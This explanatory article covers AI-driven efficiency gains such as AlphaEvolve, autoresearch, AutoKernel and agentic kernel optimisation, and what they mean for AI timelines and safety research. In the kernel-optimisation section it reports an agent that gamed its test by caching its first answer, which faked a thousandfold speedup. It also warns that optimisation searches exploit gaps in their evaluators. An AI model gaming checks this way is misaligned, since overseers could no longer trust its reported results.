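# Efficiency gains from automated engineering and their effects on AI safety research

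## What efficiency gains are and why their effect on safety is disputed

In artificial intelligence, an efficiency gain is a change that lets a developer reach the same model performance with less computation or money. Human engineers have found such gains throughout the field's history, and AI systems now find some too. In automated engineering, AI systems write, test and optimise the software that trains and runs AI models, sometimes including their own successors.

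People who worry about harm from advanced AI disagree over whether to welcome the savings. Safety research (work to make models less likely to cause harm, or to find out whether they would) consists largely of experiments on models, so cheaper computing allows more of it. Cheaper computing also allows more capability research, which makes models more able, and so it may shorten timelines, meaning that people would expect AI systems to reach given levels of capability sooner.

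### What gets cheaper

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train, run or experiment on models. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the training data. This uses compute once per model, while inference, which means running the finished model to get answers, uses a little compute for each query. Developers can trade training compute against inference compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more training compute cuts inference compute roughly tenfold. If AI systems do part of AI research,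 inference efficiency determines how many of these automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can support.

Engineering labour is a separate expense. Engineers write, debug and tune the training code, and laboratories have hired more people to do this work. OpenAI's staff, for example, grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, according to a figure Tadepalli uses. An AI system that writes the code saves engineers time even if its code runs no faster than a human's.

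Much of the most specialised engineering goes into kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation, such as multiplying matrices, on an AI chip. The chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and a poor kernel leaves the arithmetic units idle during the fetch. A better kernel does the same arithmetic in less time, which lowers the cost. Most published estimates of efficiency count operations, so they miss this kind of gain.

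Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Heim and Pilz in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. Chips account for part of the drop, since the number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms account for more of it, having halved the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over four years, those rates compound to a fourfold gain from hardware and a fortyfold gain from algorithms, or about 160-fold together, close to the 200-fold fall in cost.

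Researchers often combine hardware and methods into one quantity, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A developer who halves the compute needed for a result has in effect doubled their compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares this to acquiring a larger fleet of hardware. The measure works badly for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the teacher's compute budget. This apparent thirtyfold gain does not help anyone build a model better than the best existing teacher.

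An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, inspect and retrain. Outside researchers are those who work on AI safety but not for a company that trains frontier models (the most capable of their day). They can use an open-weight model without paying for its original training, but they still pay for inference and any retraining, and the work still takes their time.

### How fast efficiency improves

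For some years the standard estimate was that efficiency improved about threefold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues reached this figure in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by comparing 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the post-training that later turns the model into an assistant or teaches it to reason. The figure was never very precise, and Epoch AI, using updated data, gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

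Ho came back to the question with other co-authors. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks, the standard tests of the field. They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k · log F + b

The parameter k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share the same data and methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models met this requirement and gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year (exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6).

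The formula for yearly improvement divides by k inside an exponential, so small errors in k cause large errors in the result. The Llama 2 models alone have a k of 0.20 and give a fourfold improvement a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12 and gives a twentyfold one. Estimates across the three families range from a factor of 1 (no progress) to a factor of 50.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, reached a still higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks and measured how quickly the size of the smallest training run fell at each score level. The weighted average across the levels was a 57-fold fall a year, which he rounds to 60, and the median was 16-fold. His overall guess is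 20-fold.

Scher's results for single levels run from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests that the method is fragile. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two models with wasteful training runs, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. Scher removed both and got 44-fold and 16-fold, and the critic dropped the claim. The critic's stronger objection is that newer models reason at length before they answer, so part of what looks like cheaper training is a cost shifted to inference. Scher accepts this but thinks inference is too cheap for it to matter much.

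For inference, Tadepalli relies mainly on the prices of open-weight models. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year. For training, an Epoch AI literature review gives a guess of 10-fold a year, including post-training, and notes that the guess might be different on another day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute for fixed performance | Range |
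|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, most capable models | about 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catch-up in training, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× around an overall guess of 20× |
| Tadepalli | Inference, open-weight models | about 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
| Epoch AI | Training, all stages | about 10× | 2× to 50× |

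The difference between these rates matters in practice. Some AI governance proposals would have governments monitor every training run above a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that as efficiency improves, the threshold has to keep falling, until dangerous models can be trained on clusters too small to monitor. The compute required would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and in about thirteen and a half months if it improved 60-fold a year.

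Distinguishing catch-up progress from frontier progress resolves some of the disagreement. Catch-up progress is how quickly followers reproduce a leader's results with less compute. Followers know the result is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that better methods produce at a given amount of compute. Nobody can observe it directly, because nobody has used older methods with today's compute budgets. Scher measured catch-up. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis because they wanted to study the link between a model's final training run and its capability. Scher objects that this exclusion makes little sense for catch-up, since existing models will in practice help to train later ones, and he seems right on that narrow point.

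A deeper reason for the spread is that an efficiency gain may depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing recent improvements from a small transformer, the design behind most current language models, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Earlier work had implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale the improvements they tested accounted for less than tenfold. They also trained LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. When they extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct,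 measured on a logarithmic scale.

If that is correct, most of the apparently steady flow of inventions was a couple of inventions that helped more as budgets grew, and developers with big budgets got most of the benefit. It would also limit what automated engineering can do by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that even a leap in algorithm quality brings limited advances until developers have the training compute to exploit it. The evidence is thin, though. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³.

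Evidence from released models is more encouraging for small developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a fixed, rather low score on a broad test of knowledge fell 50-fold. This need not contradict the experiments, which mostly tested model design on very small runs. The 50-fold figure includes everything a developer might improve, including data and distillation. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of the measured progress.

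Researchers also disagree about how much efficiency gains advance the frontier, which matters more for timelines than any of the catch-up figures. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year on their scale, and that more than half of this, about 0.3 units, would have come even with training compute held constant. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to scale. Their data end in March 2025, early in the spread of reasoning models, which may explain part of the difference between the two findings.

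### Why efficiency is hard to classify

Differential technological development is the idea that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, because that order matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, a vaccine that exists before an outbreak saves people who would die if it arrived two years later. For AI, the idea is usually taken to mean that safety research should advance relative to capability research.

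Following this advice requires distinguishing safety research from capabilities research. A technique for detecting lies in a model's answers is fairly clearly safety research. A faster kernel is neither, because it multiplies matrices just as quickly in a run that trains a stronger model as in an experiment that checks whether the model lies.

Suppose a laboratory spends a tenth of its compute on safety, and its engineers halve the compute that every experiment needs. The safety team can run twice as many experiments, but so can everyone else, so the ratio between them stays at one to nine. Whether this changes which comes first, safety methods or the capabilities they are meant to control, depends on what limits safety research. If the limit is experiments, safety may keep pace. If it is the time people need to think or governments need to pass laws, a faster schedule hurts safety even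 though the team can run twice as many experiments. The effect also depends on the kind of saving. A method that saves compute only in enormous training runs is of little use to an outside researcher, who may benefit a good deal from cheaper inference on an open-weight model.

People disagree about how efficiency gains affect AI safety. Some think the gains mainly shorten AI timelines, leaving less time for safety research. Others think the gains are neutral because they speed up safety and capability research alike. The most optimistic think the gains help safety by making its experiments cheaper, so that researchers outside the large laboratories can afford them.

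## AlphaEvolve: what an AI optimiser saved at Google

In May 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score on a test. Google applied it to the software and chips behind its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped make its own successors cheaper to train. Google published figures for the savings.

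### How the loop works

An engineer first supplies a program that works, however badly, and marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change. The engineer also writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores, such as its speed.

The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, describes the rest of the process as a loop. Controlling software picks an earlier version of the program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model reads the prompt and proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. The software makes the edits and sends the new version to the evaluator, which runs and scores it. The new version then goes into the database, and if it scored well, the software is likely to pick it as a later starting point. The database also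 keeps programs that differ from the highest-scoring ones, so that the search does not spend all its time on small variations of one idea.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve got most of its proposals from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster of its two models, and occasional better ones from Gemini 2.0 Pro. To save compute, the evaluator can run easy tests first and drop proposals that fail. When Novikov and colleagues turned off evolution and showed the model the same starting program every time, the system did worse on both mathematical problems in the comparison. One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results, a search procedure that finds faster ways to multiply small matrices, took 15 successive edits.

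Language models often propose code that is wrong or slow, and the evaluator rejects it without anyone having to read it. However, the method only works on problems a program can score. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026), a news report on the later product, warns that the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for instance by producing fast code with subtle errors that the tests miss. A model's honesty is much harder to score than a kernel's speed, so a good deal of safety research can't use this kind of loop until someone finds a reliable score.

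### What Google saved

The result most directly relevant to training concerns a kernel for multiplying matrices. A chip cannot hold two large matrices in its fast memory, so the kernel splits them into tiles and processes these in turn. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip, and what else is using the memory. Engineers can search for the best size for every shape, which interrupts research, or write a general rule for choosing it, which is slow and difficult.

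AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that sets tile sizes for one important kernel in Gemini's training. A tile size affects only how the chip divides up the work, so a bad proposal could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong. The evaluator timed each candidate rule on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The team collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users actually ran, then used half for the search and the other half to test the result. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

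AlphaEvolve also saved Google labour. According to the white paper by Novikov and colleagues, tuning this kernel used to take several months of dedicated engineering and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the engineering took "weeks". Either way, kernel engineers are scarce enough that the labour saving may have been worth more to Google than the 1%.

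For inference, AlphaEvolve worked on FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, the step in which a transformer relates each part of a text to the others. It edited code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers do not normally touch. The kernel became 32% faster ("up to 32.5%" in the announcement), and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. Human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Both speedups apply to one configuration of one model on GPUs, the general-purpose AI chips that Nvidia and others sell. They cover only the attention step, so the saving per query was smaller.

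Another saving came from scheduling. A data-centre machine that has run out of memory cannot accept another job, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a given job, so that fewer end up in this state. Google tested the formula in a simulator, then adopted it in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, a large amount of hardware at Google's size. But the formula is based only on ordinary processors and memory, so it is unclear how much of the recovered capacity is useful for training models.

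AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. Other design tools caught the same flaw later in the process, so this change probably saved little by itself.

Nearly all of this directly benefits only Google, which uses the tiling rule and the attention code in its own systems. The white paper prints the scheduling formula, but AlphaEvolve fitted it to Google's mix of jobs and machines, so another company would have to run its own search.

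Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found the engineering results impressive, though he thought Google had published too little for him to judge them in depth. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), he asked the team to say how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing its results had taken, including the failures. He was writing mainly about the mathematical results, but the same figures matter for the engineering ones. According to the white paper, a search needs thousands of samples from the language models, and AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating a single candidate. Timing a kernel presumably takes far less. Without the actual figures, nobody outside Google can work out the net saving.

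### Why a 23% faster kernel saved only 1%

The gap between the two percentages follows from Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967 for how much a whole program speeds up when one part of it does. If the part takes a fraction f of the total running time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes S times faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The first term in the denominator is the time spent on everything else, which does not change, and the second is the time the improved part now takes. The fraction of total time saved is therefore

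1 − 1/S = f · (1 − 1/s)

Google published the saving, 0.01, and the kernel's speedup, 23%, so the formula gives f, the share of training time that the kernel used to take. If "23% faster" means that the kernel does 23% more work per second, then s = 1.23, its running time falls by 18.7%, and f = 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5.3%. If it means that the kernel takes 23% less time, then f = 0.01 / 0.23, or about 4.3%. In both cases, the kernel used to take roughly a twentieth of Gemini's training time. However, the published 1% is rounded and could represent anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the true share could be anywhere from half to one and a half times this estimate.

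Amdahl's law also limits the saving. Even if AlphaEvolve had made this kernel infinitely fast, Gemini's training time would have fallen by only 4 to 5.5%, the share the kernel used to take. To save more, Google would have to speed up other kernels, and it would need 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time.

The saving from one optimised kernel is small compared with the rate at which efficiency improves anyway. At threefold a year, the lowest of the central estimates for training, developers cut the cost of a given result by 1% in a little over three days. A laboratory that ran such searches on every part of its training code might save much more, but Google has not published a figure for that.

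### What the 2026 update adds

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure. Chip designers now use it regularly on the next generation of TPUs. In two days, it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache (the small, fast store next to a processor), a task that had previously taken people months. It cut by 20% the surplus data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and helped shrink the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. The update has no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% from 2025 is still the only one.

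The customers' results are much larger. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. The search took three weeks and covered nearly 6,000 candidate programs, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). Schrödinger, which makes drug discovery software, sped up both training and inference for its molecular models roughly fourfold. All these numbers come from Google or its customers, and InfoQ points out that there are no independent benchmarks.

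One reason Klarna got a doubling when Google got 1% is that Klarna's search covered a training pipeline, while Google's covered a single kernel within one. Google's specialists had probably also tuned their code much more already. If so, teams without kernel engineers have the most to gain from automated engineering, and most outside researchers are in that position.

The update mentions safety once, listing "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models" among the fields where AlphaEvolve has helped. It gives no details or numbers.

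Nobody outside Google could use AlphaEvolve when Davis wrote in June 2025. Google opened a private preview that December, announced in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), and made the tool available to every Google Cloud customer in July 2026. Customers run the evaluator on their own machines, so they pay for that compute as well as for the service. The July announcement does not give the service's price.

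Outsiders had copied the method long before that, although Google kept most of what AlphaEvolve found to itself. Within three weeks of the original announcement, a developer released OpenEvolve, an open-source version. Another open-source version, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems and can run on open-weight models.

### Autoresearch and AutoKernel

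In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a much simpler loop with no database or population of rival programs. An AI agent changes something in the script that trains a small language model, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, and trains the model for about five minutes. If the model then predicts unseen text better, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it undoes the change.

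Over two days on a single GPU, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, a success rate of about 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, though Fortune (2026) notes that it was still fairly small. According to VentureBeat, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

That 11% saving is eleven times Google's percentage. The agent could edit the whole training script and was scored on the trained model, so f did not limit it. It also started from a far smaller model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the value of some improvements depends on the size of the training run, so the same 20 changes might not save 11% on a model like Gemini. This hardly matters to outside researchers who train small models, because the test was at about their scale. Karpathy's code is public and runs on one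 GPU.

*AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) applied the same keep-or-undo loop to kernels. The open-source tool first measures how much of a model's running time each kernel takes, then uses Amdahl's law to decide where the agent should start. If a kernel takes 60% of the running time, making it 1.5 times faster speeds up the whole model 1.25 times, while the same improvement to a kernel that takes 5% gives a speedup of only about 1.02 times. (The paper prints 1.03, but its own formula gives 1.02.) Each experiment takes about 90 seconds, so an agent can run 300 to 400 in a night. Every candidate must pass five kinds of correctness test before the tool measures its speed.

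On an Nvidia H100 chip, AutoKernel's version of RMSNorm, an operation that keeps the numbers inside a model in a steady range, ran up to 5.29 times faster than the one in PyTorch, the standard open-source library for neural networks. AutoKernel was much slower at matrix multiplication, for which PyTorch uses Nvidia's own heavily tuned code. At the largest size, AutoKernel's kernel took more than three times as long. By Jaber and Jaber's own estimate, matrix multiplication typically takes 60 to 80% of a large transformer's GPU time. If RMSNorm took 5%, a 5.29-fold speed-up would save only about 4% overall.

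These measurements also show less about AI agents than they seem to. The paper labels the kernels in its results "starters", meaning the versions that come with the tool and that the agent starts from. There is less evidence that the agent improves on them, and most of it is results reported by users, including first place on a public leaderboard for summing the numbers in a vector.

### How the baseline makes the multiple

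In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) at Intellifusion, a company in Shenzhen, had AI agents write three kernels for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One of them ran 1,101 times faster than the PyTorch version.

The PyTorch versions were plain reference code. The team also timed FlashInfer, a library of kernels that specialists have tuned for inference, against them. Dividing the agents' speedup by FlashInfer's shows how much the agents improved on the library.

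| Kernel | FlashInfer over PyTorch | Agents' kernel over PyTorch | Agents' kernel over FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K indexer | 52× | 1,101× | about 21× |
| Sparse attention | 10× | 181× | about 18× |
| Mixture of experts | 47× | 93× | about 2× |

Most of the 1,101-fold speedup is therefore what any serious attempt at optimisation would gain over plain code. The 21-fold speedup over a tuned library is still striking, but the kernel's task explains some of it. In DeepSeek's recent models, each new piece of text attends only to the 2,048 most relevant earlier pieces, which the top-K indexer picks. If there are no more than 2,048 earlier pieces, the indexer should pick them all. The agents' kernel checks for this and skips the scoring, while the PyTorch version calculates every score regardless. The shortcut applied in 69 of the 128 test cases, where the kernel ran between 477 and 5,366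 times faster than PyTorch. In the other 59, it ran between 107 and 756 times faster. The shortcut is legitimate, but a test with longer texts would have produced a much smaller headline speedup.

The best independent check was of the mixture-of-experts kernel, which sends each piece of text to a few of a model's many sub-networks. In the official evaluation of a kernel-writing contest, it ran 1.71 times faster than FlashInfer, somewhat below the 2 times that the team had measured on its own machine.

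Some of the agents' early speed-ups were false. The test program reused the same inputs from one run to the next, and one agent exploited this by writing a kernel that stored its first answer and returned it on every later run. The kernel passed the correctness checks and appeared to be more than 1,000 times faster than PyTorch. People had to spot the trick and write rules against it. They also redirected agents that got stuck on small adjustments, but they wrote none of the kernel code. Luo and colleagues conclude that deep expertise in programming these chips is not always necessary.

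The speedups are smaller still against the best human code. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an agent to optimise FlashAttention, which experts have rewritten for each new generation of chips. Averaged over many test cases, the agent's kernels ran 1.16 times faster than FlashAttention-3 on one generation and 1.46 times faster than FlashAttention-4 on the next. The speedup over FlashAttention-4 fell to 1.10 times on a set of shapes from production use. People sent the agent 162 messages during the work, mostly short questions such as whether a measured gain was real. An earlier agent that worked without such questions used about $660 of model queries over 62 hours and reached half the speed of FlashAttention-3.

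Both teams released their kernels, so anyone with the right chips may use them, though Intellifusion's fit only models built like DeepSeek's. Those models are open-weight, so an outside researcher could run them on rented Blackwell chips and get cheaper experiments without writing any kernel code. Amdahl's law applies here too, so the cost of a whole experiment will fall by a much smaller factor than the kernels' running time.

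### OpenAI's cheaper answers for guests

OpenAI reportedly made a saving in June 2026 that is larger than any Google has claimed for Gemini, but much harder to assess. OpenAI engineers told colleagues they had cut the cost of inference by more than half, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users*, which relies on a report in The Information from one unnamed person. OpenAI used the new methods to serve people who use ChatGPT without an account, and the number of GPUs needed for them fell to a few hundred.

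The report does not give the number of GPUs before the change, so nobody can check the halving. Guests get a very limited version of ChatGPT, and the methods may not work as well on the full product. Nothing indicates that an AI system found them, so this may be ordinary human engineering. OpenAI has not released the methods, so it alone gets the savings and decides whether its safety researchers can use any of the freed chips.

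At about the same time, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-source method that speeds up inference by 60 to 85%, according to The Decoder. If that means 60 to 85% more queries from the same chips, each query needs 38 to 46% less compute. That is close to the saving OpenAI kept to itself, and outside researchers can try DeepSeek's method on their own models.

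## Anthropic's code-speed test and what it says about timelines

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs the same small test on every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The faster code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

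Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Anthropic cautions in a footnote that these multiples don't represent real-world training speedups. The multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, as it did with Intellifusion's 1,101-fold kernel. A frontier laboratory's main training code is presumably already too well optimized for one person to speed it up fourfold in an afternoon. Anthropic thinks comparing the models with each other and with the human is more informative than the multiples themselves, because they all start from the same code.

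The comparison with the human is also limited because four to eight hours is short for this kind of work. Google's engineers used to spend months on a single kernel. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recent system cards (documents describing a new model's abilities and risks, published by its developer) include longer comparisons, in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem. The same models often failed at complex debugging.

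The test also doesn't measure whether Claude can decide what to work on, since Anthropic sets the goal. Anthropic tried to measure that separately, using 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each answer was better than what the researcher did. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But the researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments. At 127 others, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. So although Claude is well ahead of people at speeding up code it has been given, it is probably still behind good researchers at choosing what to try.

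### How an efficiency gain moves dates

Suppose that a certain level of capability requires a certain amount of effective compute, and that effective compute grows by a factor of G every year. A one-off efficiency gain multiplies effective compute by g. Developers then have at once what they would otherwise have waited for, and the date on which they reach the capability moves forward by

Δt = ln(g) / ln(G) years

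*75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts growth in training compute at about 5-fold a year, from higher spending and better hardware, and growth in efficiency at about 3-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives G = 15.

The 1% that AlphaEvolve saved in Gemini's training then brings powerful AI forward by ln(1.01) / ln(15) = 0.0037 years, or about 1.3 days. A doubling of efficiency brings it forward by 0.26 years, or about three months. Mistaking Anthropic's 52-fold result for a real training speedup would make the estimated date nearly a year and a half earlier, so the footnote is important.

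The faster the background growth, G, the less time any single gain is worth. The same post adds another 3-fold a year for improvements after training, which raises G to 45 and cuts the value of a doubling to about two months. If shortages of power or money stopped the growth of compute, and only methods kept improving at 3-fold a year, a doubling would be worth seven and a half months.

The effect on timelines also depends on what human engineers would have achieved without automation, since they tune kernels too. If Google's engineers would have found the same 1% saving a few months later, AlphaEvolve only moved it forward by those months, and the long-run effect on dates is close to zero. Automated engineering shortens timelines to the extent that it finds gains people would have missed or found later.

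The formula also bears on the dispute about safety. Suppose a laboratory gives a constant share of its compute to safety experiments, and the amount of experimental work is measured by the effective compute it uses. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, half of all the effective compute the laboratory uses before a given milestone is used in the last three months. Doubling efficiency lets the safety team do twice as much each month, but it also brings the milestone forward by three months. The team therefore does the same amount of experimental work before the milestone as it would have otherwise, with three months less to think about the results.

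An outside researcher with a fixed number of chips does better. Their effective compute grows only as methods improve, 3-fold a year, so losing the last three months removes about a quarter of their work. But they do twice as much each month, so they still run roughly one and a half times as many experiments. This assumes that the efficiency gain helps their small experiments as much as it helps a frontier training run, which is often untrue.

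### When gains recur or compound

A gain that recurs every year raises the growth rate, so it saves more time the more distant the goal is. Suppose a capability needs a thousand times today's effective compute. At 15-fold growth a year, developers get there in about 31 months. A single doubling of efficiency saves about three months, however distant the goal is. An extra doubling every year raises the annual growth factor, G, from 15 to 30 and saves about six months. It would save about twelve if the capability needed a million times today's effective compute.

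Compounding is a stronger condition, because each gain must make the next one easier to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls this positive recursive gain. A system achieves it by helping to build a successor that needs less work to improve by the same amount, or that improves more with the same resources. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini is a weak form of this loop, but the loop's strength matters more than whether it exists.

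*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at the AI evaluation group METR, gives a test for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even when the company adds no staff or chips. Better efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort improves efficiency. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than one.

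Two of the three links have rough estimates. Efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3-fold a year, so the paper sets the return to research at ln(3) / ln(3) = 1. For capability, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. The remaining link, from capability to research effort, therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

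The measured value is lower, at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Spreading that gain over the 16 points gives ln(4) / 16 per point.

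Anthropic itself thinks its staff overestimated their gains. METR surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same method would be only 2 to 4% per point. The difference between the surveys may partly explain why sceptics disagree about how much stronger the loop would have to be to sustain itself. Cunningham's figures imply about 1.8 times, while the futurist Ramez Naam says 5 to 10 times in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026. Replacing Anthropic's poll with METR's survey in Cunningham's calculation gives 3.6 to 7.3 times, which overlaps with Naam's range.

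Even below the threshold, AI can help a company go faster every year, though the company may still depend on more chips and people to keep accelerating. Cunningham and his co-authors expect this effect to strengthen, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Kernel work is unlikely to produce compounding gains, because there is a limit to how fast a kernel can run. A kernel that already uses half of the chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Even if every kernel in a training run doubled in speed, the saving would bring dates forward only once, by three months. Training methods have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again, but checking whether a new model design works takes far more resources than timing a kernel. The paper therefore predicts that AI will cause bursts of progress in the parts of AI research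 that are easy to check, and that these bursts will stall when the other parts become the constraint.

### Whether a shortage of compute caps the gains

Researchers have to test new training methods to find better ones, and testing uses chips. By one estimate, about 10% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that never directly became a product. If AI systems multiply research labour while the number of chips stays the same, chips may become the limit on progress.

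How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace compute. A laboratory with plenty of researchers and few chips might design its experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones, or its researchers might end up waiting for chips. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back research.

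With σ = 0.5 and equal weight on labour, L, and experimental compute, E, research effort R is

R = 1 / (0.5/E + 0.5/L)

This has the same form as Amdahl's law with f = 0.5, since extra labour speeds up only half of the work. The table shows how much research effort increases when labour grows but compute stays fixed, again with equal weights.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
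| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 10× | 30× |
| Unlimited | 2× | no limit | no limit |

A hundred times more automated researchers would therefore multiply research by between two and thirty. Nobody knows which column is right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the one attempt it cites to measure σ at AI companies as inconclusive. The best evidence would come from giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

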